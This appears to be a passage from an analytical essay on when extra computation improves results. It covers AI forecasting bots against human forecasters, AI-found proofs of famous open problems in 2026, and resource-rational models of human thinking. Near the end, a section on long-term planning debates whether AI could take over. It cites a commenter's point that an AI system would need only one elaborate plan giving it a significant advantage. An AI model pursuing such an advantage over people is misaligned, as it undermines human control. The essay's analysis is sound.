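$$\text{expected error} = p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

If an event has a true probability of 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21. Someone who says 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 0.5 has one of 0.25. Being ten points off adds only 0.01, and more thinking cannot reduce the expected error below 0.21.

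The sampling model from the driver's choice of route gives a similar result. If all true probabilities are equally likely, a forecaster who imagines $k$ outcomes and makes the best use of them has an expected error of $\frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{6(k+2)}$.

| Samples | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.181 |
| 100 | 0.168 |
| Unlimited | 0.167 |

The first sample brings a third of the possible gain, and a hundred samples bring 98%. When the driver only has to pick the faster route, the first sample brings two thirds.

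However, the "true" probability depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives an event a 70% chance, but a phone call would reveal whether the chance is 90% or 50%, each equally likely. The call reduces the expected error from 0.21 to 0.17, which is four times the gain from correcting a ten-point misjudgement. So a machine that reads more news than a person can forecast better even if it reasons no better.

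### AI systems against professional forecasters

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued against expecting AI to become a superintelligence that escapes ordinary limits. They named forecasting as one area where AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people. The wording on their site, AI Snake Oil, refers to forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were most confident that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of people using simple automated tools.

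An AI forecaster is usually a general language model inside a program that takes it through a long research process. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that it is slower and more expensive than an ordinary chatbot because it does more work. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between such bots and people. In the early 2026 contest, described in Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus compared them as a team with the ten best bots.

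Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists how the bot team has scored against the professionals. Zero would be a tie.

| Season | Bot team's points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus calculates these points from the logarithms of the probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, trailing by 20 points is like giving 57% to something that happened when the other team gave it 70%. Trailing by 0.26 points is like giving it 69.8% instead of 70%. The summer result is therefore practically a tie, and the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.935).

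The tie may slightly overstate the bots' skill, because a team of the season's ten best bots probably includes some that were lucky. On the individual leaderboard, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction looked more likely to hold in 2025, when the professionals led by 20 points, than it does now. It has held so far in that the bots have caught up with the team of professionals but not passed it.

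Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. In the spring of 2026, the best AI system came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points, while the best person had 621. AI systems took first and second place in September, as AFP reported the following month in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI system had won the Cup before.

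Part of a bot's advantage in such a contest may come from answering more questions than most people do. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a fairly simple bot finished 33rd in the spring Cup, ahead of about 97% of the 1,130 people. But only 54 people had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them, behind most of the group. A machine with enough computation can answer every question, which can raise its rank a lot even if each answer is no better than a person's.

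Another comparison, ForecastBench, includes "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction. As of October 2025, their average squared error was 0.081, and that of the language model GPT-4.5 was 0.101. If the superforecasters had known every true probability, a gap of 0.02 would mean that the model was typically 14 percentage points off. By July 2026 the gap had probably closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, though, so the comparison relies on adjusting for how hard the questions were.

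In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the conclusion. It argues that an AI system tied to market prices will follow the market's overreactions to news. It also hasn't found language models to be as good as superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small.

The market price, however, is a very good forecast. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Copying the price is a heuristic that takes almost no computation, because the traders have already done the forecasting. A forecaster who can use it has very little accuracy left to gain, at least as far as the benchmark can measure.

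A small gain in accuracy can still be worth a lot of money to someone who can use it repeatedly. Suppose a market sells a contract for 60 cents that pays a dollar if an event happens, and a forecaster knows that the event has a 70% chance. The best long-run policy is to stake a quarter of one's money, which then grows by about 2.2% per bet. After 500 such bets, $35 would typically have become $1.7 million. The founder of a forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months. This could be luck, as Alexander says of another founder's stock-market returns, but it wouldn't require seeing the future much more clearly than other traders. (Real markets also run out of people willing to take such large bets.)

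### What made some bots better than others

It is hard to tell how much of the bots' improvement came from computation, because developers also had newer models and more experience building bots between the middle of 2025 and the summer of 2026. In Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), prize-winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average and the others used 1.0, which suggests that information mattered. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which 39 developers answered, found that the program around the model made a much larger difference once everyone was using leading models.

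Adding more bots didn't help. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.1 points, while a team of the top ten trailed by 0.26. Most of the extra bots were individually worse forecasters.

### A million attempts and a checker

A proof is either valid or not, so chance doesn't limit mathematicians as it limits forecasters. If a statement has a proof, an unbounded reasoner could find it by checking every possible proof in order of length. When the statement in an open problem is provable, the headroom is therefore as large as it can be, because people have no proof yet.

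Mathematicians can also recognise success much more easily than they can achieve it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean, a program from 2013, reduces the need to check a proof repeatedly by hand. A mathematician writes out the argument in a precise language, and Lean tests whether each step follows from the rules. An agent with a checker like this can find a proof even if nearly all its attempts are wrong.

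If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $q$, at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. For example, $q$ might be one in a million.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The driver got most of the benefit from the first imagined day, but here the first thousand attempts are nearly worthless, and someone who judged the method by them would give up. A person who makes 1,000 serious attempts in a career will almost certainly fail, while an agent with 3,000 times the budget will almost certainly succeed.

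The checker has to be extremely reliable. If only one in a million attempted proofs is correct, even a superb human referee who passes just one wrong proof in 100,000 would pass about ten wrong proofs for each correct one.

Assuming that attempts are independent also overstates the benefit of extra attempts, because copies of the same model tend to have the same blind spots. If a proof needs an idea that the model never produces, more attempts don't help. Problems also differ in difficulty. Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability one in ten on the first of ten problems, one in a hundred on the second, and so on down to one in ten billion on the last. A thousand attempts at each problem would solve about three of them, and a million would solve about six. Each tenfold increase in the budget solves about one more problem, until none are left.

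### Open problems solved in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. A day later, it withdrew three preprints that had a sign error. Retraction Watch reported the release and the withdrawal that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

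That success rate would be terrible in most jobs, but in mathematics the failures waste only computation. A forecaster can't make 4,000 predictions and keep the best 372, because nobody knows which are best until the events have happened. Mathematicians can check right away which results are correct, although this still takes effort when there is no formal proof. The Xena Project noted in November that about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check.

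One result has a rough published cost. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to a problem that had been open for about 90 years. The proof shows that, under the equations for the motion of fluids, a flow that starts out smooth can break down. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents and that they took 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of one agent working nonstop. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the computing cost in the millions of dollars, which is more than the prize for solving the problem.

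Then, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. This tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Forecasters on Metaculus had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035.

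The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take a person 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day. But the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after one day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several checking programs accepted the proof.

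In his 2019 talk, Griffiths had used the zeros of this function as an example of what human limits put out of reach. He suggested that a superintelligent system watching people should infer that we can't calculate the zeros, not that we aren't interested in them. Computers had already calculated trillions of them, though, all on the predicted line. Because there are infinitely many, calculating them faster could have disproved the hypothesis but never proved it. A proof required a different procedure, as did the last $20 of the laptop buyer's possible gain.

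Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge didn't disclose how much of Anthropic's computing power he used to find that procedure.

### What the systems had besides computation

These results show what well-funded AI systems can do on problems that people had failed to solve, but not how much of their advantage over people came from computation. Their training covered far more mathematics than any person has read and taught them methods that a mathematician would need years to learn. They also work faster than people and don't tire.

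They also had human help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge writes that he chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and guided the work to a setting where they might apply. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends 41 days later with a proof of a more general hypothesis. A year earlier, the same amount of computation would have been used with an older model and without OpenAI's result.

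The Navier–Stokes proof has an even more complicated history. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, summarises a complaint by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, using AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a breakthrough in August. OpenAI launched its agents after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts he and Alpöge had entered into its software, and says he got no answer about training.

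The rumour alone could have made the attempt seem more worthwhile. Someone who doesn't know whether a problem is within reach has to weigh millions of dollars of computation against a small chance of success. Hearing that others have solved it raises their estimate of that chance, and so the expected value of the computation, even if they learn nothing about the proof. OpenAI also gave its model's recent "step change in performance" as a reason for trying, which suggests that it didn't expect a larger budget to be enough with an older model.

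The best evidence on the effect of computation alone comes from running one model at different effort settings, as in the tests of DeepSeek's model on contest problems. But those problems already had known answers. Separating computation from other factors in research would require giving the same model the same open problems and hints, then comparing the results from one agent, a hundred agents and 10,000 agents.

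### When to stop searching and look for a new idea

A resource-rational theory of mathematics suggests that more computation could even make some discoveries less likely. In *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, Aenugu (2026) argues that mathematicians invent new concepts because their minds are too limited to continue with the old ones. John Napier, for example, found long multiplications tedious and error-prone, so he invented logarithms, which replace multiplication with addition.

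In this theory, a problem-solver keeps track of how much progress each unit of computation brings. A long decline is a "bottleneck". It suggests that the solver should stop searching with the current concepts and look for a new one, which is worthwhile if

$$\text{cost of finding the concept} + \text{cost of solving the problem with it} < \text{cost of continuing as before}$$

where all three are expected costs. A small working memory also favours concepts that group many things together. Someone who has to find one item among a million may need a million checks. If the items are in groups of ten, and the groups are themselves in groups of ten, and so on for six levels, 60 checks are enough.

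Suppose a mathematician expects to need 1,000 more hours to solve a problem with the old concepts. Finding a new concept would take 600 hours and using it another 100, so looking for one is faster. Now consider a machine that searches 1,000 times faster than the mathematician but is no faster at inventing concepts. It can solve the problem with the old concepts in an hour, so inventing a new one would only slow it down. Even if the new concept would also save the mathematician 50 hours on each of 40 later problems, it would save the machine only two hours in total on those problems, far less than the 600 hours needed to find it. A machine that was 1,000 times faster at both would make the same choice as the mathematician.

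Aenugu supports the theory with episodes from the history of mathematics, not experiments, so the evidence doesn't show how much of the ability of today's systems comes from computation and how much from knowledge. Language models have also learned the concepts that limited human minds produced. Aenugu considers it an open question whether the models can invent new ones, and cites a study in which GPT-2 couldn't come up with the idea of zero but learned it quickly from a few examples. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its failure is weak evidence about current models.

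The Riemann proof provides some evidence on each side. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, and Alpöge describes Claude making suggestions that astonished him. But the proof is 17 million lines long, only partly because Lean requires every step in full. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively. Although a computer can check the proof at its current length, people who want to understand the argument will need better concepts to shorten it.

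## What decides how much more computation buys

In 2026, large computing budgets made it possible to solve famous problems in mathematics but only brought AI forecasters level with the best human forecasters. The gains in the earlier cases vary just as widely. In the table, the baseline for each gain is what people achieve now or, for programs and models, what those systems achieve with less computation or a simpler method.

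| Problem | What limits the result | Effect of more computation | Best strategy | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two options | Chance | Shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of samples | Same, with more samples | About 8 percentage points |
| Correcting a first guess | What the person knows | Each step removes a fixed share of the error | Same, or exact calculation | Small if each step removes a lot, otherwise large |
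| Avoiding rare disasters | Whether the danger comes to mind | Makes exaggeration unnecessary | Direct calculation replaces biased samples | Tiny for avoiding the danger, larger for pricing protection |
| Predicting from few past cases | Amount of data | Little, unless it provides a better prior | A pretrained model may replace the simple rule | Usually a few percentage points, occasionally over 10 |
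| Planning three steps | The rewards on offer | Reveals the remaining rewards | Seeing everything replaces selective search | About 2 points out of 17.6 |
| Playing chess | Size of the game | Depth grows with the logarithm of computation | Same, with a better-trained program | Roughly 40 to 140 rating points per doubling |
| Exam questions for reasoning models | What the model can solve | Accuracy rises, then levels off | Can change as problems grow | From nothing to 40 percentage points |
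| Forecasting | Chance and information | Shortfall shrinks quickly | Same, with more research | None so far over the best team of people |
| Open problems in mathematics | Finding a proof | Little for a long time, then a solution | Often a new procedure | From unsolved to solved |

More computation tends to help a lot when the answer already follows from what a person knows. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a player who computed for long enough could find it. More computation would not tell a driver whether the bridge or the tunnel will be faster today, because nothing the driver knows determines the answer.

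How quickly performance improves with more computation is a poor guide to how much the improvement matters. Chess programs need enormous amounts of computation to look a few moves further ahead, but doing so can win the game. A driver who imagines three days of traffic instead of one makes noticeably better choices, yet saves only a few minutes on some trips.

### Picking the best of many candidates

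Another common use of computation is to produce many candidates and keep the best. An architect might sketch ten floor plans and build one of them, while a machine could draw up a million. If the quality of random candidates follows a bell curve and the architect can tell which plan is best, the best of $k$ candidates has an average quality of roughly

$$\text{average of all candidates} + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

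where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the candidates vary. This approximation is a little too high, so the table gives more exact values. Its last column compares the result with the best of ten other candidates from the same source.

| Candidates | Standard deviations above average | Chance of beating the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 91% |
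| 1,000 | 3.2 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 99.999% |

Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 cm, so the tallest of ten men is about 11 cm taller than average, the tallest of a thousand about 23 cm, and the tallest of a million about 34 cm. Going from ten candidates to a million takes 100,000 times as much work and roughly triples the advantage over an average candidate.

In a contest, though, having a hundred times as much computation is almost decisive. If one architect draws ten plans and a rival draws 1,000, each of the 1,010 plans is equally likely to be the best, so the rival has the best one 99% of the time. This is true whether or not quality follows a bell curve.

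How much the best of a million candidates beats the best of ten depends on how quality is distributed. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of ten already averages about 91, so a million candidates can add only nine points. In other cases, candidates that are ten times as good might be a hundred times as rare, as can happen with the profits of new companies. The best of a million is then typically about 300 times as good as the best of ten.

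The architect must also recognise a good plan. If the correlation between judged and true quality is 0.5, the gain is half what it would be with perfect judgment, and the plan that looks best out of a million is on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. An architect with perfect judgment would do slightly better choosing from just 100 plans. Checkers helped reasoning models and mathematicians because they made good candidates easier to recognise.

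### Why near-optimal thinking can leave a lot to gain

Resource-rational accounts may seem to imply that extra computation is worth little. The reasoning would go like this:

1. People's heuristics get close to the best result possible with their computing budget.
2. Each further step of thinking brings less than the one before.
3. So a much larger budget would add little.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. Let $G(t)$ be the gain from thinking for $t$ minutes, and let $\lambda$ be what a minute of thinking costs the person. Someone who stops at the best time, $t^*$, satisfies

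$$G'(t^*) = \lambda \qquad \text{and} \qquad G(t) - G(t^*) \le \lambda\,(t - t^*)$$

for every longer time $t$. In words, one more minute is worth about what it costs, and no longer stretch of thinking is worth more than it costs. The costs in both formulas are human costs. If a person is right to stop after ten minutes at $1 a minute, another 90 minutes could still add up to $90, and thinking a million times as long could add almost $10 million.

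How much extra computation adds depends on how the gain grows beyond the point where the person stopped. The table shows four possibilities, all with diminishing returns and an optimal stopping time of ten minutes for this person.

| How the gain grows | Added by 10 times as much thinking | Added by a million times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall halves every two minutes | $2.89 | $2.89 |
| Shortfall is inversely proportional to time | $9 | $10 |
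| Every doubling of time adds the same amount | $23 | $138 |
| Gain is proportional to the square root of time | $43 | $19,980 |

The top row resembles adjusting a first guess, and the second resembles taking more samples. In the third row, the gain grows as it does with deeper search in chess. The bottom row resembles picking from candidates whose quality varies as much as company profits might. An observer who sees the person stop after ten minutes can't tell which row applies, because the person stops at the same moment in all four.

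The table also applies only to an agent that continues what the person was doing. Neither formula applies to an agent that can run a procedure no brain can run, like the full calculation for the laptops. Lieder and Griffiths build this restriction into their method by treating the brain's limits as fixed while they derive the best heuristic. They note that one may have to redo the analysis if the limits change enough.

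### Better reasons to expect small gains

More computation would help little on some problems, for reasons unrelated to how well people think. Chance may decide most of the outcome, relevant facts may be missing, the best option may already be obvious, or the options may be almost equally good.

Evolution seems to give a more general reason. The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. If more computation had led to much better choices, people with slightly more powerful brains would have had more surviving children, and brains would have kept growing. Brains stopped growing, so perhaps more computation wasn't worth much.

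This argument has some force for problems that mattered to our ancestors, such as finding food or judging whom to trust. But it repeats the stopping rule above, with food as the limited resource. It suggests at most that a slightly larger brain wasn't worth the extra food, harder births and longer childhood. A brain uses about 400 kilocalories a day, which an ancestor had to hunt or gather. That much energy now costs less than ten cents as electricity.

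Evolution also favored computation only when it led to more descendants, so it would never have selected for the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It was limited to neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor performs billions of operations in that time. No mutation ever produced fast processors, so selection can't have eliminated them for using more resources than they were worth.

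### Plans for the distant future

In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that computation helps less as plans reach further into the future. They compare strategy with weather forecasting. Sophisticated models predict the next few days much better than simple ones, but this advantage shrinks for later dates until a rule of thumb does just as well. Companies and countries are unpredictable too, because so many people react to one another.

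The advantage can fade quickly. If an error in measuring the weather doubles every two days, making the initial error a thousand times smaller extends a useful forecast by only 20 days. That would greatly help someone planning for next month, but not someone planning for next year.

Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to make a far better engineer than chief executive, because others can test an engineer's designs right away, while a company may need years to find out whether its strategy was good. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have a large advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers. They think extra computation helps most with the parts of a plan, and that people can use it for those parts while still choosing the strategy themselves.

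Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, but the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If skill at processing information were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores.

But leaders may need many other qualities as well. If a job depends equally on nine unrelated traits, including intelligence, and goes only to people three standard deviations above average overall, those people will average just one standard deviation above the mean on each trait. More intelligence would still make any of them better at the job. The Swedish scores also rise with company size, from 5.8 for executives with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 for those with at least 250. And all these scores fall within the narrow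 human range, so they can't show what someone could do after reading everything a large company records. An executive can read perhaps a few hundred pages a day, so most of those records never reach the person who decides the company's strategy.

Unpredictability doesn't rule out useful long-term plans either. A company can't forecast the economy ten years ahead, but it can save money, train staff and keep several options open, all of which help in many possible futures. In a contest such as chess, seeing slightly further than the opponent may also be enough to win. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that an AI system would need to find only one elaborate plan that gave it a significant advantage.

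The contrast between mathematics and forecasting in 2026 fits their distinction so far. But the forecasting contests mostly cover the next few months, so they don't test strategy over many years.

### What cheaper thinking makes possible

The case for large gains from more computation starts with its low price. Training Braun's chess network took about 100 billion searches and would cost about $43. A person examining three positions a second, the speed Griffiths guessed for Kasparov, would need more than 1,000 years to examine that many. At the average American wage, that time would cost about $310 million. Kasparov chose which positions to examine far better than the network did at first, but the network's searches are about seven million times cheaper, which makes up for many bad choices.

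*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) explains much of human thinking by limits that machines need not share. A person has less than a million hours of experience to learn from and a single brain with a fixed capacity, and can't directly copy what they have learned into someone else's brain. These limits make one another worse. For example, if people could exchange thoughts as easily as computers exchange files, a person who was short of time could hand part of a problem to a thousand other brains.

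Machines can learn from many lifetimes of data, and one machine can pass on what it has learned to any number of others. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on more than 400 billion tokens. Griffiths calculates that a person speaking without a break would need over 5,000 years to produce as many words.

People cope with limited computation partly by setting subgoals, such as completing one side of a Rubik's cube first. The fastest human solvers use methods that take about 50 moves, but exhaustive computation has shown that no position needs more than 20. The human methods fit into a short booklet, whereas the shortest solutions have no simple structure that a person could learn. An agent with enough computation can plan to the end and needs no subgoals. Griffiths thinks this explains why expert Go players find some moves by AI systems alien. A system may choose a move because it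 slightly improves the chance of winning much later, even if it achieves nothing a player would recognise as a goal.

Thinking differently does not necessarily produce much better results. The booklet and the 20-move solution both solve the cube, and the shorter solution is better only for someone who cares about the number of moves. People have also found ways around their limits. Griffiths describes language, teaching and scientific journals as ways to combine the work of many brains, so a person often has access to far more computation than one brain provides, as when a forecaster copies the market price. Some machines also face human limits. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth, which would have to learn quickly and use little computation.

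Small improvements can add up over a long plan. If a plan has 500 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds less than 1% of the time. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds 61% of the time. On a test of single steps, the two agents would differ by less than one percentage point. Small improvements in accuracy matter less when the agent can notice and correct mistakes, as people can in most everyday plans.

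Cheap computation also makes more problems worth attempting. Suppose four problems are worth $100 each and take 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 hours of thinking to solve. A person whose time costs $30 an hour should solve only the first and keep $70. A machine that thinks at the same speed for three cents an hour should solve all four and keep about $367. About $30 of the extra $297 comes from the first problem, and the rest comes from the three that the person was right to ignore. Psychologists who compared the two only on problems people attempt would therefore miss about nine tenths of the machine's advantage.

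### When the best strategy changes suddenly

As the cost of a minute's thinking falls, the best strategy can stay the same over a wide range and then change suddenly. The laptop buyer, for example, should go straight from comparing two features to comparing all twelve once a minute is worth less than $0.50. The expected gain then jumps by $20, but the gain minus the cost of time doesn't jump. A procedure in between may never be best. If comparing five features took 25 minutes and gained $65, comparing either two or twelve would always be better, whatever a minute was worth.

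Psychologists often describe the mind as having a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one. In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) found that whether a mind does best with such a pair depends on how much the problems vary and how hard it is to decide which system to use. Under a plausible range of conditions, the best combination is a fast system that doesn't deliberate at all and a slower, more accurate one. *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (Milli et al., 2017) covered both single choices between two options and planning over several steps. There, too, the first of two systems was fast but prone to error.

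An invented example shows how cheaper thinking affects such a mind. Half the questions are easy and half are hard. The fast system correctly answers 98% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones, and the slow system correctly answers 99% and 90%. A right answer earns $1. Fast answers are free, and deciding which system to use costs a quarter as much as a slow answer. The table shows average earnings per question in cents.

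| Cost of a slow answer | Always fast | Choose a system each time | Always slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | **76.5** | 71.5 | 64.5 |
| 20 | 76.5 | **79.0** | 74.5 |
| 2 | 76.5 | **92.5** | **92.5** |
| 0.2 | 76.5 | 93.9 | **94.3** |

Having both a fast and a slow system is best only when a slow answer costs between 2 and 23.3 cents. The mind should always deliberate if the cost is lower and never if it is higher. Accuracy jumps from 76.5% to 94% as the cost falls below 23.3 cents, but rises by only half a point when it falls below 2 cents and the mind gives up its fast system. An agent whose slow answers cost less than 2 cents might therefore think very differently from a person and still choose almost equally well.

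People's choices can also change gradually with the time available. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, gave 30 people small logic puzzles with eight possible answers, one of them right. Participants had 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. The less time they had, the more they fell back on answers that had often been right before. Ortega and Stocker describe this with the formula

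$$P(\text{answer}) \propto P_0(\text{answer})\; e^{\beta\, U(\text{answer})}$$

where $P_0$ is how often the person gives an answer out of habit, $U$ is how good the answer seems for this puzzle, and $\beta$ measures how much the person can think. In the fitted model, $\beta$ rose roughly in line with the logarithm of time. Each doubling of time therefore multiplied the odds of the right answer over any wrong one by a constant factor. If that factor were three for every wrong answer, someone who was right half the time would improve to 75%, then 90%, then 96%.

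This doesn't contradict the idea of sudden changes, because participants didn't know in advance how long each puzzle would stay on the screen. So they couldn't pick one strategy for puzzles shown briefly and another for those shown longer.

### What a faster machine can and can't replace

A faster machine may need a new program, or it may simply run the old one faster. Russell and Subramanian introduced the idea of asymptotic bounded optimality partly to separate good designs from details of speed. Let $V^*(l, M, n)$ be the worst result that program $l$ achieves on machine $M$ in any situation of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be the same machine made $k$ times as fast. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some fixed $k$ for which

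$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n)$$

for every other program $l'$ and all sufficiently complex situations. In other words, any weakness of the program is one that a fixed increase in speed can make up for, however complex the situations become.

The grid of disks shows what happens when a program falls short of this standard. A planner who adds up every path can handle only about 20 more rows on a machine a million times as fast. A grid with 50 rows has 563 trillion paths, but the method that compares the totals at each disk needs only 1,225 comparisons. Even if the fast machine added up a whole path in one step, it would take about 460,000 times as long as an ordinary machine using the better method.

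The definition ignores constant factors in speed, which makes sense for judging programs but not results, because the same factor can matter far more in one task than in another. Having eight times as much time made one copy of Stockfish almost unbeatable by another, whereas a driver who can mentally simulate traffic eight times as quickly improves their choices by at most a few percentage points.

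An agent that doesn't know its deadline also needs at most a constant factor more computing speed to do as well as one that does. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that runs the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then those for two, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Whenever someone interrupts it, the last procedure it finished had at least about a quarter of the elapsed time. On a machine four times as fast, it therefore does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadline does on the original machine. People find it hard to work out in advance how long to think, and an agent with computation to spare can use this scheme instead.

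Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs will stay the same over a fairly wide range of speeds, with exceptions at both ends. On a very small machine, a slight increase in speed or memory may change which program is best. On a very powerful one, the agent can compute the perfect choice directly, without shortcuts. In the web game, almost any computer can add up all eight routes. In chess, no computer is nearly powerful enough to compute the perfect choice, so programs have kept the same basic design, a selective search guided by a judgement of each position, even as they have become vastly faster.
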